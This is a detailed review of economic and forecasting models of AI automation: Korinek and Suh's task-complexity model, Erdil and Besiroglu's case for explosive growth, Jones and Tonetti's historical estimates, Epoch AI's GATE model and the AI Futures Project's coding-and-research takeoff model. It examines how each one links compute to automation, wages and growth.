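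The reviewer also doubted whether the model could represent the most important kind of software progress. In one comparison of two network designs, the newer one's advantage grew with the size of the training run. If the pattern continued from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, a fixed multiplier would understate the advantage by a factor of about 150. Some techniques also seem to do more than save compute. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the reviewer wouldn't have been shocked if another trick of that kind had led rapidly to AGI. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models took this technique much further. The Full Takeoff Model can count them only as better software or more inference compute, so its forecast misses any change they have made to which tasks are hard for AI.

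## Economic growth models in which the hardest tasks decide the outcome

Davidson's threshold distribution has a maximum, which effective compute eventually reaches. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) compares distributions like this with unbounded ones, in which there is always some work that machines cannot do. In the paper's model, this difference can determine whether wages rise forever or collapse.

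### Tasks in compute space

Korinek and Suh break work down into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' facial expressions. They hold the list of tasks fixed. On their account, a new occupation such as writing prompts for AI systems only recombines tasks people already did, like drafting an instruction, reading the result and deciding whether to try again.

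Every task has a complexity, preferably measured as the number of FLOP a machine needs to perform it. An automation index I grows at a constant rate g, and machines can perform any task whose complexity is below I. A task's complexity is therefore its threshold, the index stands in for effective compute, and the automated share x is the cumulative distribution of thresholds evaluated at I. In the basic version, unlike in Davidson's model, automation doesn't speed up the index's growth.

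Korinek and Suh's measure of complexity is loose. They define a task's complexity by the compute needed to perform it, but their evidence that the index grows comes partly from the compute used to train leading AI systems, which was doubling about every six months. Davidson treats training compute and the compute needed to perform tasks separately. But the algebra doesn't depend on the units, so the results hold for any single index that rises steadily through a fixed order of tasks.

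### When labour stops being scarce

Suppose the economy has K units of capital and L workers, and that one unit of either does the same amount of any task it can perform. Capital spreads over the automated tasks, which gives K/x per task, and workers spread over the rest, which gives L/(1−x). Output is

Y = B × [x × (K/x)^((s−1)/s) + (1−x) × (L/(1−x))^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

where B is overall productivity and s is the elasticity of substitution, which is below one. As long as K/x is larger than L/(1−x), the human tasks are the scarcer ones and a worker earns more than a unit of capital. Labour is therefore scarce when

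K/L > x/(1−x)

Once automation passes that point, so few tasks still require people that some workers return to tasks machines can also do. An additional worker then adds exactly as much output as an additional unit of capital, output becomes B × (K + L), and the wage falls to B, even though some tasks can still be done only by people. That point doesn't depend on s, so even very strong bottlenecks don't postpone the fall in wages.

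If the capital stock is fixed, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and s is 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before that share reaches 91%. Saving can prevent or delay the fall, because with a larger capital stock the fall comes at a higher share of automated tasks. How wages change over time depends on whether K/L grows faster than x/(1−x).

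### A bounded distribution and a thick tail

With a bounded distribution, x reaches one at some finite level of the index, I_max. Korinek and Suh use the simplest shape, in which every order of magnitude of the index automates the same share of tasks:

x = log I / log I_max

As x approaches one, x/(1−x) grows without limit and eventually exceeds any finite capital stock. Wages therefore fall to B before machines can do the last task, however much people save. Korinek and Suh expect a bound because the brain has finite computing capacity.

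For the unbounded case they use a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks left to people is

1 − x = I^(−a)

A small value of a means a thick tail, with many tasks at very high complexity. Since I grows at rate g, the remaining share shrinks at the constant rate m = a × g. Each year machines take over the same fraction of whatever is left, and they never finish. Late in this process x/(1−x) also grows at rate m, so labour stays scarce only if capital grows at least that fast. In the long run, the fastest that capital can grow is

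G = (B − ρ − δ)/η

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, δ is depreciation, and η measures how reluctant people are to shift consumption from one year to another. With Korinek and Suh's values (B = 0.5, ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.1 and η = 2), G is 18% a year. They set s at 0.5, which gives three ranges.

| Remaining tasks automated each year (m) | Long-run growth of wages | With these parameters |
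|---|---|---|
| Up to 9% | m/(1−s) | 2m, the same as output |
| 9% to 18% | (G − m)/s | 2 × (18% − m), slower than output |
| Above 18% | None | Wages fall to B and stay there |

In the lowest range, capital is plentiful and only the pace of automation holds wages back. The highest possible wage is then B/(1−x)^(1/(1−s)), the same form as the output ceiling with unlimited AI labour. In the middle range, wages rise for ever but more slowly than output, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. (The proposition as printed puts that share at one, but the proof in the appendix leads to zero.)

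The limits of these ranges depend heavily on B, the yearly output of a unit of capital once it can do everything. If B were 0.2 instead of 0.5, G would be 3%, and wages would collapse at any m above 3%. The thickness of the tail matters just as much. If the index doubled every six months, as training compute did, each OOM would automate about a quarter of the remaining tasks at an m of 18%, but less than 2% of them at an m of 1%.

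### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 61% of tasks already automated, because they count everything that machines and other capital do today. Their percentages therefore aren't comparable with Davidson's, which start from the tasks people performed in 2020. Korinek and Suh base their dates for full automation on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI was five to 20 years away.

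| Scenario | Distribution of complexity | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Unbounded, m = 1% | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded, full automation in 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded, full automation in 5 years | Takes off earlier | Collapse after about 3 years |
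| Bout of automation | A mixture of the two shapes | Fast at first, then slower | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.4, so a fall to B = 0.5 leaves workers with a little over a third of their original pay in an economy growing at 18% a year. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. After some years, enough capital accumulates to make labour scarce again, and wages resume their rise. A collapse in wages would therefore not prove that full automation was near.

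Bounded and unbounded distributions would differ less in practice than they do in the algebra. If the index took two centuries to reach the top of a bounded distribution, most of that period would be much the same as if there were no top. The brain's finite capacity is a good reason to expect a limit somewhere, but it is little help in estimating how many tasks lie close to that limit or when machines will reach it.

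### Fixed factors and extra distributions

A thick tail also protects wages only if capital can keep growing. Korinek and Suh rerun the business-as-usual scenario with an added factor in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income. Wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. With a fixed factor, each extra unit of capital adds less output, so people eventually stop accumulating it. Automation continues, so x/(1−x) keeps rising and must at some point overtake the capital stock.

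Automated research pushes the other way. Korinek and Suh give research tasks their own complexity distribution, with automated share z at the current index. Growth then becomes explosive once

z / ((1 − x) × (1 − θ)) > 1

where θ says how much existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries. If θ is −2, so that discoveries get much harder as knowledge accumulates, and machines do half of research, the condition holds once they also do more than 83% of other work. Wages then rise along with output, even if labour is no longer scarce, because B itself grows. To get this formula, however, Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution to one, which removes the bottlenecks that drive their other results.

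Two more extensions add social limits on automation and differences in worker skill. The first gives each task a second threshold, the level of the index at which society allows its automation, since people may want human judges or priests long after machines could replace them. Under the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start to hold automation back after year 14 and would eventually give up almost all of the output the economy could have produced. The second extension limits how complex a task each worker can do. Machines overtake less skilled workers first, and a shrinking group of the most skilled earns ever higher wages.

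Each extension adds a distribution, but all of them still use the same index. None of them includes the separate cognitive and physical tasks promised in a footnote of the paper. If AI automates office work quickly while robotics stalls, the model can therefore represent this only by placing physical tasks higher on a single scale.

### How wide a spread would prevent explosive growth

Even if the distribution has a maximum, the thresholds might be spread so widely that automation takes most of a century and growth never becomes dramatic. This is one of nine arguments against explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. They find this argument more compelling than most of the others but still think it is unlikely to be right.

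They offer an example in which automation raises world output ten-thousandfold. Spread evenly over 80 years, that is growth of about 12% a year, well short of explosive. Over 35 years or less, growth would exceed the 30% a year that counts as explosive. If effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, the average in Davidson's simplest calculation, a 35-year transition would need thresholds spread over 17 or 18 OOMs, and an 80-year one would need 40. In detailed studies of AI, the largest gap that Erdil and Besiroglu found between the first noticeable economic effect and full automation was about ten OOMs. They conclude that takeoff could last about 30 to 40 years at most.

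This reply is weaker than it looks, because growth in its slowest case is close to the 30% boundary. A ten-thousandfold rise over 40 years is 26% a year. If full automation raised output only a hundredfold, spreading the rise evenly over 18 years would be enough to keep annual growth below 30%. The case against the objection therefore depends on the other reply, that growth wouldn't be spread evenly.

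When s is below one, the last tasks to be automated limit output the most. The table shows the output ceiling for unlimited AI labour, with s = 1/2, in two scenarios. In the first, machines automate 1% of all the original tasks each year. In the second, they automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, as in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario.

| Years | Tasks left (1% of all tasks a year) | Highest possible output | Tasks left (1% of remaining tasks a year) | Highest possible output |
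|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.23 | 90% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 80% | 1.56 | 82% | 1.49 |
| 50 | 50% | 4 | 61% | 2.7 |
| 90 | 10% | 100 | 40% | 6.1 |
| 99 | 1% | 10,000 | 37% | 7.3 |

In the first history, the ceiling initially rises 2% a year, and its growth rate passes 30% a year only when about 8% of tasks are left to automate. Growth becomes explosive even though automation takes a century. In the second history, growth never becomes explosive, but an observer would struggle to tell the two histories apart for the first 20 years.

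Erdil and Besiroglu's second reply assumes the first history. They acknowledge this by making the reply conditional on full automation being possible, and they describe a steady 1% of tasks being automated each year. But the objection as they state it also covers a fat-tailed distribution, in which automation slows as the remaining tasks get harder. Their reply works if the thresholds are spread widely but evenly, and has little force against a tail like Korinek and Suh's. In that case, the argument has to rest on the claim that the gap is no more than about ten orders of magnitude.

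They argue that if people still did 10% of tasks and the elasticity s were 1/2, unlimited machine labour could raise output a hundredfold, and growth would be explosive if this happened quickly. They consider this argument less robust than their others, partly because machine labour would not be unlimited. They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers. They also accept that an elasticity below about 1/3 would prevent very large increases in output, but think such a value is probably outside the plausible range.

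### Inferring the pace of automation from economic history

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a lower elasticity between tasks, 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu took their range of 0.45 to 0.87 from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, because they include the effect of firms changing which tasks they automate. This is a good argument for a lower figure, but not for 0.3 in particular. With 10% of tasks left to automate, lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the output ceiling from 100 times to about 27 times.

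In Jones and Tonetti's model, which doesn't use compute, each task has one productivity for capital and another for labour, and firms automate a task when machines become the cheaper way to do it. Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarises sources, to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. For American private business, they use automated shares of 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

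These figures imply that machines took over between 1.6% and 1.9% of the remaining tasks each year in all three periods. Korinek and Suh assumed a similar constant rate in their business-as-usual scenario, so the past resembles a thick tail on these numbers. But history covers only the first four-fifths of the tasks, and a steady rate so far is compatible with either kind of ending.

Jones and Tonetti use the automated shares and official productivity data to calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. They also calculate that if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in productivity, measured as output per unit of all inputs combined, would have disappeared. The tasks left to people would have held back overall productivity.

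The AI tool's estimates are the weak point. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, the 3.6-point advantage of machines falls to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary and plan to repeat the measurement many times. The results have already changed. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put capital's advantage over labour and general productivity combined at five points or more. The late March version puts its advantage over labour alone at three points or more.

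Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. One version extends the historical trends in private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. They run each version under three assumptions about the last tasks to be automated.

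| The last tasks | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them by some date | Growth explodes, after about 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| The share left to people shrinks towards zero | Growth rises slowly towards 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| People keep 3% of tasks for ever | Growth rises, then falls towards 0.5% a year | Growth rises much faster, then falls towards 0.5% a year |

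In the private-business version, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The three assumptions give indistinguishable paths for about 75 years. In the computer-industry version, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fastest case is too slow because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

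The 19% figure is fragile. It comes from the formula

long-run growth = D × n/(1 − D)

where n is population growth, 1% a year, and D measures how strongly output feeds back on itself through research and investment. Jones and Tonetti's private-business figures put D at 0.95. A value of 0.90 would give 9% a year, and anything above one an explosion. Seventy years of data can't distinguish these values with any confidence, particularly when one of the inputs is an AI tool's estimate of how many tasks firms have automated.

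They also calculate what would happen if AI with unlimited productivity did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. Output would rise by only 18%, or by nearly 80% if the displaced workers could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well.

Jones and Tonetti start from history, so they avoid many of the guesses in Davidson's model, including the FLOP required for AGI, the comparison with the brain and the effective FLOP gap. They also don't have to separate the date when AI can do a task from the date when firms find it worthwhile to use, since cost alone determines automation. But they assume that AI will resemble either automation in general or the computer industry. If it differs from both, for instance because one system can learn many kinds of work at once, the historical rates are a poor guide.

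Jones and Tonetti's forecasts also keep much of the single-number structure, even though they leave out compute. A single stock of ideas raises machines' productivity on every task by the same proportion, and tasks differ only in how far behind machines start. Machines therefore take over tasks in a fixed order, as they do when effective compute rises. The historical accounting lets productivity change differently on each task, but the simulations of the future don't allow this.

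They choose the three endings because their data don't favour any of them. Korinek and Suh likewise choose between a bounded and an unbounded distribution without measuring either, and Erdil and Besiroglu's strongest reply depends on machines reaching the last task. When machines take over a task, economists learn roughly where its threshold was. For a task that humans still do, they learn only that the threshold is higher than the level machines have reached, and it could be higher by half an order of magnitude or by 20 orders. Data on thresholds therefore accumulate from the bottom of the distribution, but the long-run forecasts depend on the top.

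## Epoch AI's GATE model of automation and growth

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, GATE, assumes that AI will eventually be able to perform every task. Economic data can't show how much effective compute this will take, so users choose the amount. The model then calculates how much of its income the world should spend to reach that point sooner. Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025, along with a website where readers can change the inputs and see the effect on the forecasts.

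### Three modules and one planner

GATE has three modules. The first converts spending on chips, chip research and algorithm research into effective compute. Chips get much more expensive if the stock expands quickly, and about 30% of the stock wears out each year. The second module converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can perform and the number of "digital workers" available for each one. The third combines digital workers with human workers and ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, to produce the world's output, part of which pays for more compute.

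In GATE, an imaginary decision-maker, called a social planner, makes all the choices. Each year the planner divides output between consumption and different kinds of investment, and divides compute between training and inference, to maximise the value of present and future consumption. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, human investment follows a fixed schedule. GATE's planner knows in advance how much automation each extra FLOP will bring, unless the user switches on an option described below.

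In GATE, AI doesn't do research. The speed of algorithmic progress depends on how much society spends on it, and with the default exponent of 0.14, doubling spending speeds up progress by only about 10%. Epoch AI started from evidence that doubling research labour speeds up progress by about a third, then lowered the exponent because extra money buys proportionally less extra labour. That adjustment is reasonable while research depends on a limited number of human experts, but less reasonable once AI can do the work, because money can then buy as many AI researchers as there are chips to run them.

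### From effective compute to a share of tasks

Write T for the effective compute at which AI can perform all tasks, L for the level at which new automation begins, and f for the share of tasks that machines can already do. The automated share x at effective compute C is then

x = f, if C is below L

x = f + (1 − f) × log(C/L) / log(T/L), if C is between L and T

x = 1, if C is above T

Between L and T, every order of magnitude adds the same share of tasks, as in Korinek and Suh's bounded distribution. Epoch AI set the default for f at 10%, based on computing's share of world output and a study of automation between 1987 and 2017.

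The default for T is 10^36.5 effective FLOP, and users can choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41. The default comes from Cotra's estimate of the compute needed with 2020 algorithms. GATE measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of early 2025, so the same number represents a larger requirement. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by about 0.4 OOMs a year, and five years of that would lower the requirement to about 10^34.5 in GATE's units. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in T, but it would make automation arrive earlier in the model.

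Users set L indirectly, by choosing what fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 (about 5 × 10^25 FLOP) and T lies on the rising part of the curve. The default is 0.55, though the paper gives 0.52 in one place. The distance is 10.8 OOMs, so the rising part is about 5.9 OOMs wide and starts at about 10^30.6 FLOP. On this curve, going from 20% to 100% of tasks automated takes 5.3 OOMs, compared with four in Davidson's best guess.

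| Full automation (T) | New automation begins (L) | Width | Tasks gained per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 10^29.0 | 4.0 OOMs | 22 points |
| 10^34.5 | 10^29.7 | 4.8 OOMs | 19 points |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 10^30.6 | 5.9 OOMs | 15 points |
| 10^41 | 10^32.6 | 8.4 OOMs | 11 points |

Raising T therefore also raises L and flattens the curve. A forecaster who learned only that the hardest tasks need 10^41 FLOP would have to raise the fraction from 0.55 to 0.68 to keep the estimate for the easiest tasks unchanged. Davidson's formula moves the easy tasks in the opposite direction when a forecaster revises the hard ones, but in both models a user can accidentally change the estimate for one group of tasks while revising the other.

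### Converting inference into training

The C in this function is larger than the training run itself, because GATE counts the benefit of letting AI work on a problem for longer as additional training compute:

C = training compute × J^(1/m)

J is the largest factor by which developers can usefully increase inference compute, the compute spent on running a system, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. The defaults are J = 10^5 and m = 2, so the largest useful increase in inference compute is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^2.5, or about 316.

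Take a training run of 10^31 effective FLOP. It counts as 10^33.5, which is 2.94 OOMs above L on a slope 5.94 OOMs wide, so

x = 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.94/5.94 = 0.55

AI can then perform 55% of tasks, compared with 17% from the same training run without the contribution from inference. That contribution also reduces the training run needed for full automation from 10^36.5 to 10^34.

Since J is a constant, every system gets the same 2.5 OOMs, whether it is built in 2025 or just before full automation. For the automated share, this is equivalent to lowering both L and T by 2.5 OOMs. GATE can't represent a period in which developers learn to use inference much better, or a technique that helps with mathematics but not with cooking.

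The conversion also fits poorly with Epoch AI's reason for its choice of L. Epoch AI set L at roughly the level that training compute would reach after ten years of growth, because several studies expected substantial automation within about a decade. With the help of inference, however, a training run of about 10^28.1 is enough to reach L, which takes about five years at the half an OOM a year that Epoch AI assumed. Reaching L this early may be one reason GATE's default forecasts are so dramatic in the first few years.

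Inference has a second role, which is to determine how much work AI does. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute that the planner devotes to running AI on it, divided by the compute needed to match one human worker. For a task at position i on the line from easiest (0) to hardest (1), with threshold c(i), one digital worker needs

10^(15 + 9i) × max(1, c(i)/training compute)^m

The compute needed to run AI on a task, measured in FLOP a year, is the product of two factors. The first is the minimum compute for the task, which ranges from 10^15 for the easiest task, based on early programs that recognised written characters, to 10^24 for the hardest, somewhat above an estimate for the human brain. The second is a penalty for tasks whose training-compute thresholds exceed the training run, because AI can do these tasks only by working on them for longer.

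The task halfway along the line has a threshold of about 10^33.2. With a training run of 10^31, the penalty is a factor of about 25,000. Epoch AI estimates that 10^28 effective FLOP a year were available for running AI at the start of 2025, and that amount would supply only about 13,000 digital workers for this task. Once the training run reaches the threshold, the penalty disappears and the same compute supplies about 320 million workers. AI may therefore be able to do a task for years before it does much of it.

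A reviewer of the paper for Epoch AI asked for a clearer justification of these costs. AI companies usually charge the most per unit of text for their largest models, but in GATE a larger training run never makes any task more expensive. The reviewer suggested a possible justification, that a larger model may solve a problem more directly, in fewer steps. This is plausible for hard tasks, but GATE also assumes that the newest model does the simplest ones at no extra cost. Epoch AI expects this simplification to make very little difference.

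### Why growth speeds up so early

GATE forecasts that economic growth during automation will be 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%. According to the announcement of *GATE*, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades even if research on chips and algorithms yielded only modest returns.

Much of the acceleration in growth comes before AI can do every task. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped build the model, reported that in GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They had expected explosive growth to come later.

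GATE's production function helps to explain this. Suppose the automated share rises from 30% to 40% in one year, digital workers are unlimited, and the stock of ordinary capital doesn't change. The share of tasks left to people falls from 70% to 60%, and the highest possible output rises by a factor of

(0.7/0.6)^(0.65/(1 − s))

where s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and 0.65 is the weight of labour in production. If displaced workers can't take up other tasks, s × 0.65 replaces 0.65 in the exponent. GATE's default for s is about 0.61, and the lowest value it allows is about 0.17.

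| Elasticity of substitution | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (default) | 29% | 17% |
| 0.17 (lowest allowed) | 13% | 2% |

With the default settings, a ten-percentage-point increase in automation within a year raises the output ceiling by 29% and requires training compute to grow by about 0.66 OOMs. The same increase would require 0.45 OOMs if full automation needed only 10^33 FLOP, and 0.93 OOMs if it needed 10^41 FLOP. A higher compute requirement for full automation therefore delays the acceleration and weakens it for any given growth in compute.

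Potlogea and Ho found that much stricter bottlenecks between tasks usually fail to prevent explosive growth. They then kept the elasticity at its default and assumed that society invested too little in research, investors were uncertain how far automation could go, and displaced workers couldn't change tasks. Even with all three constraints, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive around full automation.

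The table suggests that this test was less severe than it looks. A low elasticity does limited damage if workers can move to the tasks that hold back output, and so does workers' inability to move if the elasticity is fairly high. When both apply, ten points of automation raise the ceiling by only 2%. Both assumptions are extreme, but milder versions together could still make growth at 40% automation much slower than 12%. At full automation neither matters, because people no longer limit output on any task. GATE therefore supports its forecast for full automation better than its forecast for partial automation.

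### An economy that spends a quarter of its income on AI

In GATE's default simulation, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, which is hard to reconcile with what investors actually do. When Potlogea and Ho wrote, OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest AI investment plans, amounted to $500 billion. GATE also forecasts growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

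The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all their work, reaching full automation even slightly earlier would be worth an enormous sum. Making the planner undervalue research hardly changes its first-year investment. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go lowers that investment to about 15% of output, which is still far more than anyone was investing.

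Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations, including fear of regulation or taxes, the cost of robots, and conformism among investors. They conclude that the discrepancy is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But it is also evidence against the model, and they partly concede this by saying that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see. Its forecasts for the next few years depend on this spending, so any doubt about the spending applies to them too.

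Epoch AI asks readers to treat the results as conditional on the inputs, not as its own predictions. It considers GATE most useful for showing general patterns. GATE's software can fail to find the planner's best plan, so Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a surprising result still appears.

### Investors who learn the curve as they go

The uncertainty option replaces the planner's perfect knowledge with a list of possible curves. All follow the true curve at first. One continues to full automation, and the others level off at some lower share of tasks. The planner gives each curve a probability and drops a curve once AI passes the point where that curve levels off.

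For example, suppose five curves have maximum shares of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and the planner considers them equally likely. When AI passes 40%, the planner rejects the first two and gives each of the other three a probability of one third, so its confidence in full automation rises from 20% to 33%. Before that, the risk that automation will stop makes heavy investment less attractive.

Potlogea and Ho used only two curves, one in which automation stops at 30% of tasks and one with no limit, and gave them equal odds. Their planner became certain of full automation as soon as AI passed 30%, so investors had no doubts left by the time AI could do 40% of tasks and growth was 12%. Including more possible stopping points would have kept investors cautious for longer.

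In every simulation, the curve that reaches 100% is the true one. Epoch AI chose this to study the transition to full automation, but it means that investors can only receive good news. They also know T and the slope of the curve from the start, so they are uncertain only about whether progress will stop. GATE can therefore show how doubt delays investment, but not what happens if AI stalls at 40% and investors withdraw. Davidson's model also leaves out this kind of disappointment.

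### Different kinds of progress, different kinds of task

*GATE* acknowledges that its single measure of algorithm quality, A, combines improvements with quite different effects. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, lets existing abilities run on much less compute but does little to create new ones. A new network design might do the opposite. GATE treats both as increases in A, so each moves AI up the same curve. Epoch AI didn't model the two kinds of improvement separately because too little is known about how they are related.

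Epoch AI acknowledges that a single multiplier can't represent scale-dependent progress. It also doesn't account for the time chips need to exchange data, which may severely limit training runs somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 physical FLOP. GATE's default parameters allow algorithms to become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, so the run of 10^34 effective FLOP needed for full automation would take at least 10^30 physical FLOP, well within the range where this limit might apply.

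Tasks differ only in their position on the line, and Epoch AI doesn't specify which tasks belong where. Office work and manual work therefore follow the same curve, although AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world and would need robots there. If a shortage of nurses drove up their wages, the planner could speed up automation in general but couldn't direct AI research towards nursing. Epoch AI left out a separate category for physical tasks partly because it had no good measurements of their economic value or of how robots would perform them.

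The reviewer was more concerned about how people and AI work together. AI might at first take over routine tasks and make experienced professionals more productive, and later supervise or replace them. GATE uses one fixed elasticity throughout, and the reviewer thought its qualitative results might not hold if this assumption changed. Epoch AI accepts that the relationship will probably change over time. The reviewer also wanted a fuller discussion of new tasks for people, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed medicines. New tasks matter most near the end of automation, because human labor would still limit output if they kept appearing.

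Epoch AI expects GATE to make poor predictions near and after full automation. Training in the model mainly serves to automate more human tasks, so the planner stops training once none remain. In reality, further training might produce AI that can do valuable things no person can. GATE also holds general technology constant and lets AI raise output mainly by adding workers. Epoch AI left out wider technological progress partly because it could make growth accelerate without limit, which would make the planner's problem very hard to solve. Epoch AI leaves a more realistic treatment to future versions.

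One critic thought that GATE greatly understates what AI will do over the next decade or two. Some AI researchers object that it rules out a software intelligence explosion. Potlogea and Ho reply that GATE can produce such rapid software progress, but only if the whole economy grows by roughly 1,000% a year. They therefore agree that it can't represent the scenario people usually have in mind, in which AI improves rapidly while economic growth changes little.

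Sceptics have the opposite complaint, that GATE leaves out the slow spread of new technology, the need for robots and the market power of AI companies. Potlogea and Ho take criticism from both sides as a reason not to be confident in either direction. But the two sets of objections largely concern different periods, so the errors wouldn't cancel out. GATE's forecasts can be too optimistic for the next few years, because its planner spends far more than real investors do, and too conservative for the years around full automation, because it leaves out AI's contribution to research.

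## The AI Futures Project's model of coding and research ability

The model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 deals almost entirely with AI's role in AI research, which GATE leaves out. It follows the leading AI company as its systems take over first the programming and then the choice of experiments, and it does not model the wider economy. It replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the project had published eight months earlier.

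The model again derives AI's abilities from effective compute (E). E is still training compute multiplied by software efficiency (S), but the reference point is present-day training methods instead of those of 2020. One curve relates E to the share of coding tasks that AI can automate. A separate curve relates E to research taste, the ability to choose research directions and to select and learn from experiments. Research taste multiplies the value of every experiment the company runs.

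The model therefore has a single input, E, which determines both coding ability and research taste within any run. It cannot represent a training technique that improves an AI's judgement about experiments but not its programming. The project varies the position and slope of the curves between runs, and it correlates the speeds at which the two abilities improve.

The AI Futures Project describes three stages, although the same equations apply throughout. The first ends when AI can do all the coding, the second when it can do all the research, and the third when progress approaches the limits of intelligence.

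| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher's taste as well, and so do all AI research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Equal or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
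| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Takeoff in this model usually means the time from automated coder to superintelligence, so its takeoff lengths aren't comparable with those in Davidson's model. The project calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

### How a time horizon becomes a compute requirement

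The project uses the 80% time horizon to place the automated coder on the scale of effective compute. This horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with an 80% success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures task length by timing skilled people on the same tasks, most of them in software.

The project first simulates how effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone, and uses the result to convert the trend of horizon against date into one against effective compute. It extends that trend to the horizon it thinks an automated coder needs, which gives the effective compute required. It then fits an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks automated, which has to reach 100% at that level and match an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. The model uses the horizon only to set the effective compute requirement. In the discussion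 under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the authors said they could have set it another way, for instance with Cotra's biological anchors.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the authors, each chose their own inputs. Lifland estimated that an automated coder needs a horizon of around 125 years of human work. Kokotajlo called this "complete overkill" and set his figure lower. Both also expected each doubling of the horizon to take less effective compute than the one before. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite date.

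The bend matters more than the required horizon length. Suppose a system has a horizon of one hour, effective compute grows steadily, and the horizon's next doubling takes 5.5 months, Lifland's median estimate in December. The times to the required horizon below assume 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Required horizon | Every doubling takes 5.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
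|---|---|---|
| 3 years of work | 5.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 125 years of work | 8.2 years | 3.9 years |

With the bend, the horizon passes every finite length within 4.6 years, so choosing 125 years instead of three adds only six months. In Kokotajlo's version of the full model, removing the bend delayed the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. If he also assumed that the horizon doubles every four months, as it seemed to have done recently, the date was 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that the bend alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

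One commenter objected that the argument from infinity is about the measure, not about AI. We can use it to infer how the horizon will respond to effective compute, but not how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The authors replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that a system is an automated coder. That reply works if they can set the required horizon without knowing the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo doubts that they can, because someone who believes in a straight trend has to interpret horizons differently and might then choose a different requirement. A user who changes the bend but not the required horizon may therefore be combining inconsistent assumptions.

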